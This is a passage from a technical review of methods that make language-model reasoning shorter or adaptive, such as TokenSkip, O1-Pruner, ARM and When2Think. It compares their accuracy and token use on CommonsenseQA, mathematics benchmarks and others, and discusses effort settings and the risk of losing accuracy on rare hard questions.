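A model can also learn to write less by imitating short solutions. The usual procedure is to sample several solutions to each problem, keep the shortest correct one, and fine-tune the model on it. Arora and Zanette tried this with eight solutions per problem, and the fine-tuned model did worse than the original model cut off at a token limit. The procedure also discards every problem the model never solves. This reduced their 3,200 problems to about 2,200 for the smaller model and 2,500 for the larger, so neither model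 had examples of how long solutions to the hardest problems need to be.

Another method, TokenSkip, deletes the tokens that contribute least to the meaning of a finished chain of thought and trains the model on what is left.

*EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for making reasoning more efficient against ordinary chain of thought, including on CommonsenseQA. The table shows three of the methods. Chain-of-Draft only prompts the model to write very short steps, while O1-Pruner and TokenSkip train the model, O1-Pruner with a reward that depends on length. Each cell gives accuracy, with average output tokens in parentheses.

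| Model and method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary chain | 80.0 (286) | 90.6 (293) | 75.0 (579) |
| Chain-of-Draft (prompt) | 82.5 (8) | 64.8 (46) | 14.8 (145) |
| O1-Pruner (training) | 78.7 (118) | 79.2 (206) | 59.2 (455) |
| TokenSkip (training) | 79.3 (210) | 88.6 (215) | 40.8 (314) |
| LLaMA 8B, ordinary chain | 62.7 (250) | 78.7 (272) | 33.2 (740) |
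| Chain-of-Draft (prompt) | 56.4 (56) | 58.5 (141) | 23.4 (363) |
| O1-Pruner (training) | 71.3 (101) | 73.2 (232) | 37.0 (464) |
| TokenSkip (training) | 73.6 (159) | 81.9 (150) | 46.0 (355) |

Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better on CommonsenseQA with 8 tokens than with 286. The required line "Final Answer:" and a letter take up about half of those 8 tokens, so the model wrote almost no reasoning. Sprague and colleagues made nearly the same comparison, between direct answers and a chain of thought, and got the same result. In mathematics, the prompt that produced the 8-token answers lowered the model's score by 26 points on GSM8K and 60 on MATH-500.

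The LLaMA models did worse on CommonsenseQA with the short prompt. The 8B model lost 6 points and the 70B model lost 3. The 1B model, the smallest, fell from 18.5% to 4.6%. Guessing among the five options would get 20%, so the 1B model often failed to give a usable answer, and its scores are little evidence about reasoning.

With O1-Pruner, LLaMA 8B's accuracy rose 8.6 points while it used 60% fewer tokens. But Huang and colleagues trained the models on each test's own training questions, so the gain may come from practice with CommonsenseQA and its answer format, much as Com²'s trained models improved while writing less. The starting score of 62.7% also looks low, since Llama 3.1 8B got about 75% by answering directly in 2024. Training another copy on full-length solutions to the same questions would show how much the shortening contributed.

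TokenSkip lowered the MATH-500 scores of all three Qwen models by 34 to 37 points but raised LLaMA 8B's by 13. Huang and colleagues attribute this to differences in the models' architecture. Alternatively, Qwen may already have been good at these problems, and the new training may have replaced methods that worked. O1-Pruner produced the same pattern, with smaller changes.

Huang and colleagues combine accuracy and length into a single score, which is above 1 when a method beats ordinary chain of thought. The score gives accuracy less weight when the model starts out weak, so Chain-of-Draft with LLaMA 8B scores 1.15 on MATH-500 even though accuracy fell from 33.2% to 23.4%. Separate figures for accuracy and tokens are easier to interpret.

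Another option is to put the reasoning after the answer, where a user can cut it off. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. This beat direct answering in 85% of 117 comparisons, although in 2022 Wei and colleagues had found no benefit from reasoning after the answer. The gains were usually small. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 34.3% to 35.8% on GSM8K, while a LLaMA model of the same size got 95.7% with about 240 tokens of ordinary reasoning in Huang and colleagues' tests, so the instruction does not replace working through a calculation.

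### Learning when to reason

Developers can train a model to decide whether a question needs reasoning, instead of shortening every answer. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *ARM*, using training questions that included CommonsenseQA. They first taught Qwen2.5 models to answer in four formats: directly, with a short chain of reasoning, with code, or with a long chain of reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the models which format to choose.

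Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here because within about ten training steps the model used the long chain for nearly everything. Wu and colleagues therefore gave rare formats a larger reward early in training. If one of eight attempts is a direct answer and seven are long chains, a correct direct answer initially earns a reward of 8 and a correct long chain earns about 1.14. This difference shrinks to zero by the end of training, so the final reward depends only on accuracy.

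They also forced the trained 7B model to use one format for a whole test, which lets us calculate real versions of the λ thresholds. Token counts are in parentheses.

| Test | Direct answer | Long chain | λ above which the direct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 84.1 (10) | 84.0 (259) | 0 |
| OpenBookQA | 81.8 (10) | 87.4 (294) | 0.20 |
| MATH | 23.1 (13) | 77.2 (1,220) | 0.45 |
| GSM8K | 22.9 (11) | 91.8 (426) | 1.66 |

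The long chain was unnecessary on CommonsenseQA, but on OpenBookQA it raised accuracy by 5.6 points with fewer than 300 tokens. Training may explain part of the difference, since the model had trained on CommonsenseQA but not on OpenBookQA.

The choice also depends on how well intermediate lengths do. A short chain got 70.9% on MATH with 633 tokens. The long chain used 587 more tokens and gained only 6.3 points, so the penalty outweighs the gain once λ exceeds about 0.11. Setting λ to 0.15 would therefore shorten the reasoning on MATH but keep the long reasoning on OpenBookQA, because commonsense reasoning uses so few tokens that even a small gain in accuracy can outweigh the penalty.

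When the models chose their own format, they matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning on CommonsenseQA with about a quarter of the tokens, at all three sizes (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters). On MATH, choosing the format lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Wu and colleagues also tested two methods that limit length, L1 and ThinkPrune, at their shortest settings. Both lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, while a version of their own model with the same starting point didn't. That comparison favors their model because it had been trained on CommonsenseQA's training questions.

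Most other work of this kind uses mathematics. *AdaptThink* (2025) trained models to choose whether to think, using only mathematics problems. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) let a model's first token select no, short or long reasoning. This cut token use on MATH-500 by 41%, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained only that first decision, which took about 2% of the computation that earlier methods needed.

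Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained a model to control both whether it reasons and for how long. They first had the original model attempt each problem 16 times, and recorded its success rate and average length. In training, a correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.05. Direct answers got the whole bonus. For an answer with reasoning, the bonus was:

0.05 × exp(−0.9 × success rate × tokens used ÷ average tokens)

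A correct answer of average length earns a bonus of 0.020 if the original model always solved the problem, and 0.047 if it succeeded once in 16 attempts. Training therefore offers almost no reward for cutting reasoning short on a hard problem.

The next table compares the resulting model with the original 1.5B model, AdaptThink, and DeepScaleR, an ordinary reasoning model trained on the same problems. Levels 1 and 5 are the easiest and hardest problems in MATH-500. The AIME column gives the chance that at least one of three attempts is right.

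| Model | Level 1 | Level 5 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.1 (1,199) | 71.0 (6,830) | 46.0 (14,195) |
| When2Think | 95.8 (619) | 70.7 (4,554) | 56.0 (10,236) |
| AdaptThink | 94.4 (512) | 65.2 (2,525) | 44.7 (5,806) |
| DeepScaleR | 94.0 (1,250) | 75.8 (4,703) | 58.0 (8,473) |

Shim and colleagues emphasize When2Think's 10-point gain on AIME with 28% fewer tokens. DeepScaleR scored slightly higher with even fewer tokens, so the gain probably comes from more mathematics training. When2Think also chose to reason on every AIME problem, so these results can't show whether it chooses well. The benefit of choosing when to reason is clearest at Level 1, where When2Think used half as many tokens as DeepScaleR. At Level 5, it was 5 points less accurate than DeepScaleR with nearly the same number of tokens.

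Shim and colleagues' main tests cover mathematics and some university-level science, but not common sense. They also tested 1,300 MMLU-Pro questions from 13 disciplines, where accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points and token use fell by 8% to 16%. The model had learned when to skip reasoning from mathematics problems, and it rarely skipped it on these questions. The share of questions on which it reasoned fell by at most 4 points, so the savings came almost entirely from shorter reasoning.

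### Effort settings in 2026 models

Some commercial models now adjust how much they think to each request. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude adjusts both when and how much it thinks to the request's complexity, instead of using a fixed token budget. Anthropic says adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and an effort setting controls how deeply the model thinks. The default effort is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Opus 5.5, where thinking is also always on. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle between* (2026) links the effort setting in Opus 5 to business customers' worries about their AI bills. OpenAI's and Google's models also have effort levels, including the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models that Kelly and colleagues tested.

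An effort setting lets the user choose roughly what λ sets in training, which is how much accuracy each extra token must add. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, or 4 cents per thousand. At that price, λ = 0.1 means valuing a right answer at 40 cents. In the invented example, the long mathematics answer is worth paying for if a right answer is worth more than about 30 cents. The long commonsense answer, with its 1-point advantage in accuracy, is worth paying for only if a right answer is worth more than about $1.16.

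Researchers also can't compare results with thinking on and off in Fable 5 or the newer models where thinking is always on. Anthropic's *Migration guide* explains that users could turn thinking off in Opus 5 at high effort or below, but that the same request returns an error in Fable 5. The closest substitute is to run the model at low effort and record how many tokens it uses, since it may still think.

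### Rare hard questions

A model can become much less accurate on a few questions while its average score barely changes. Suppose a test has 1,000 everyday questions. On 970 of them, a model gets 85% right with or without reasoning. The other 30 have a complication that is easy to miss, and the model gets 70% of those right with reasoning and 20% without. Removing the reasoning lowers the overall score from 84.6% to 83.1%, and a test of 200 questions would be too small to detect that drop.

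Results on commonsense tests show signs of such losses. When ARM's 7B model chose its own format on OpenBookQA, it scored 84.4%, 3 points less than when it always used the long chain, so it was probably skipping reasoning on some questions that needed it. The one-pass version of Qwen3.8-27B also scored lower than thinking mode on WinoGrande. *To Think or Not to Think* found that on questions a model solves about half the time, accuracy is highest near the average length of its correct answers and falls when reasoning is much shorter or longer. A model trained to keep its output short enough for easy questions would lose the most accuracy on these harder ones.

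As a safeguard, another of ARM's modes has the model answer directly, with a short chain and with code, and write a long chain only if the three answers differ. On OpenBookQA, this happened for 21% of questions, and accuracy was 87.0%, almost as high as with the long chain every time. The saving was small, from an average of 294 tokens to 260, because the three initial answers also use tokens.

This safeguard would probably miss questions with a strong shortcut. On the car wash question, a model may well recommend walking in all three short formats, and that agreement would make the question look easy. A model that decides with its first token whether to reason has the same problem, because it decides before working out that the car must be at the car wash. Li and colleagues' pairs of near-identical questions would be a good test of whether a model trained to write less still accounts for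 hidden requirements.
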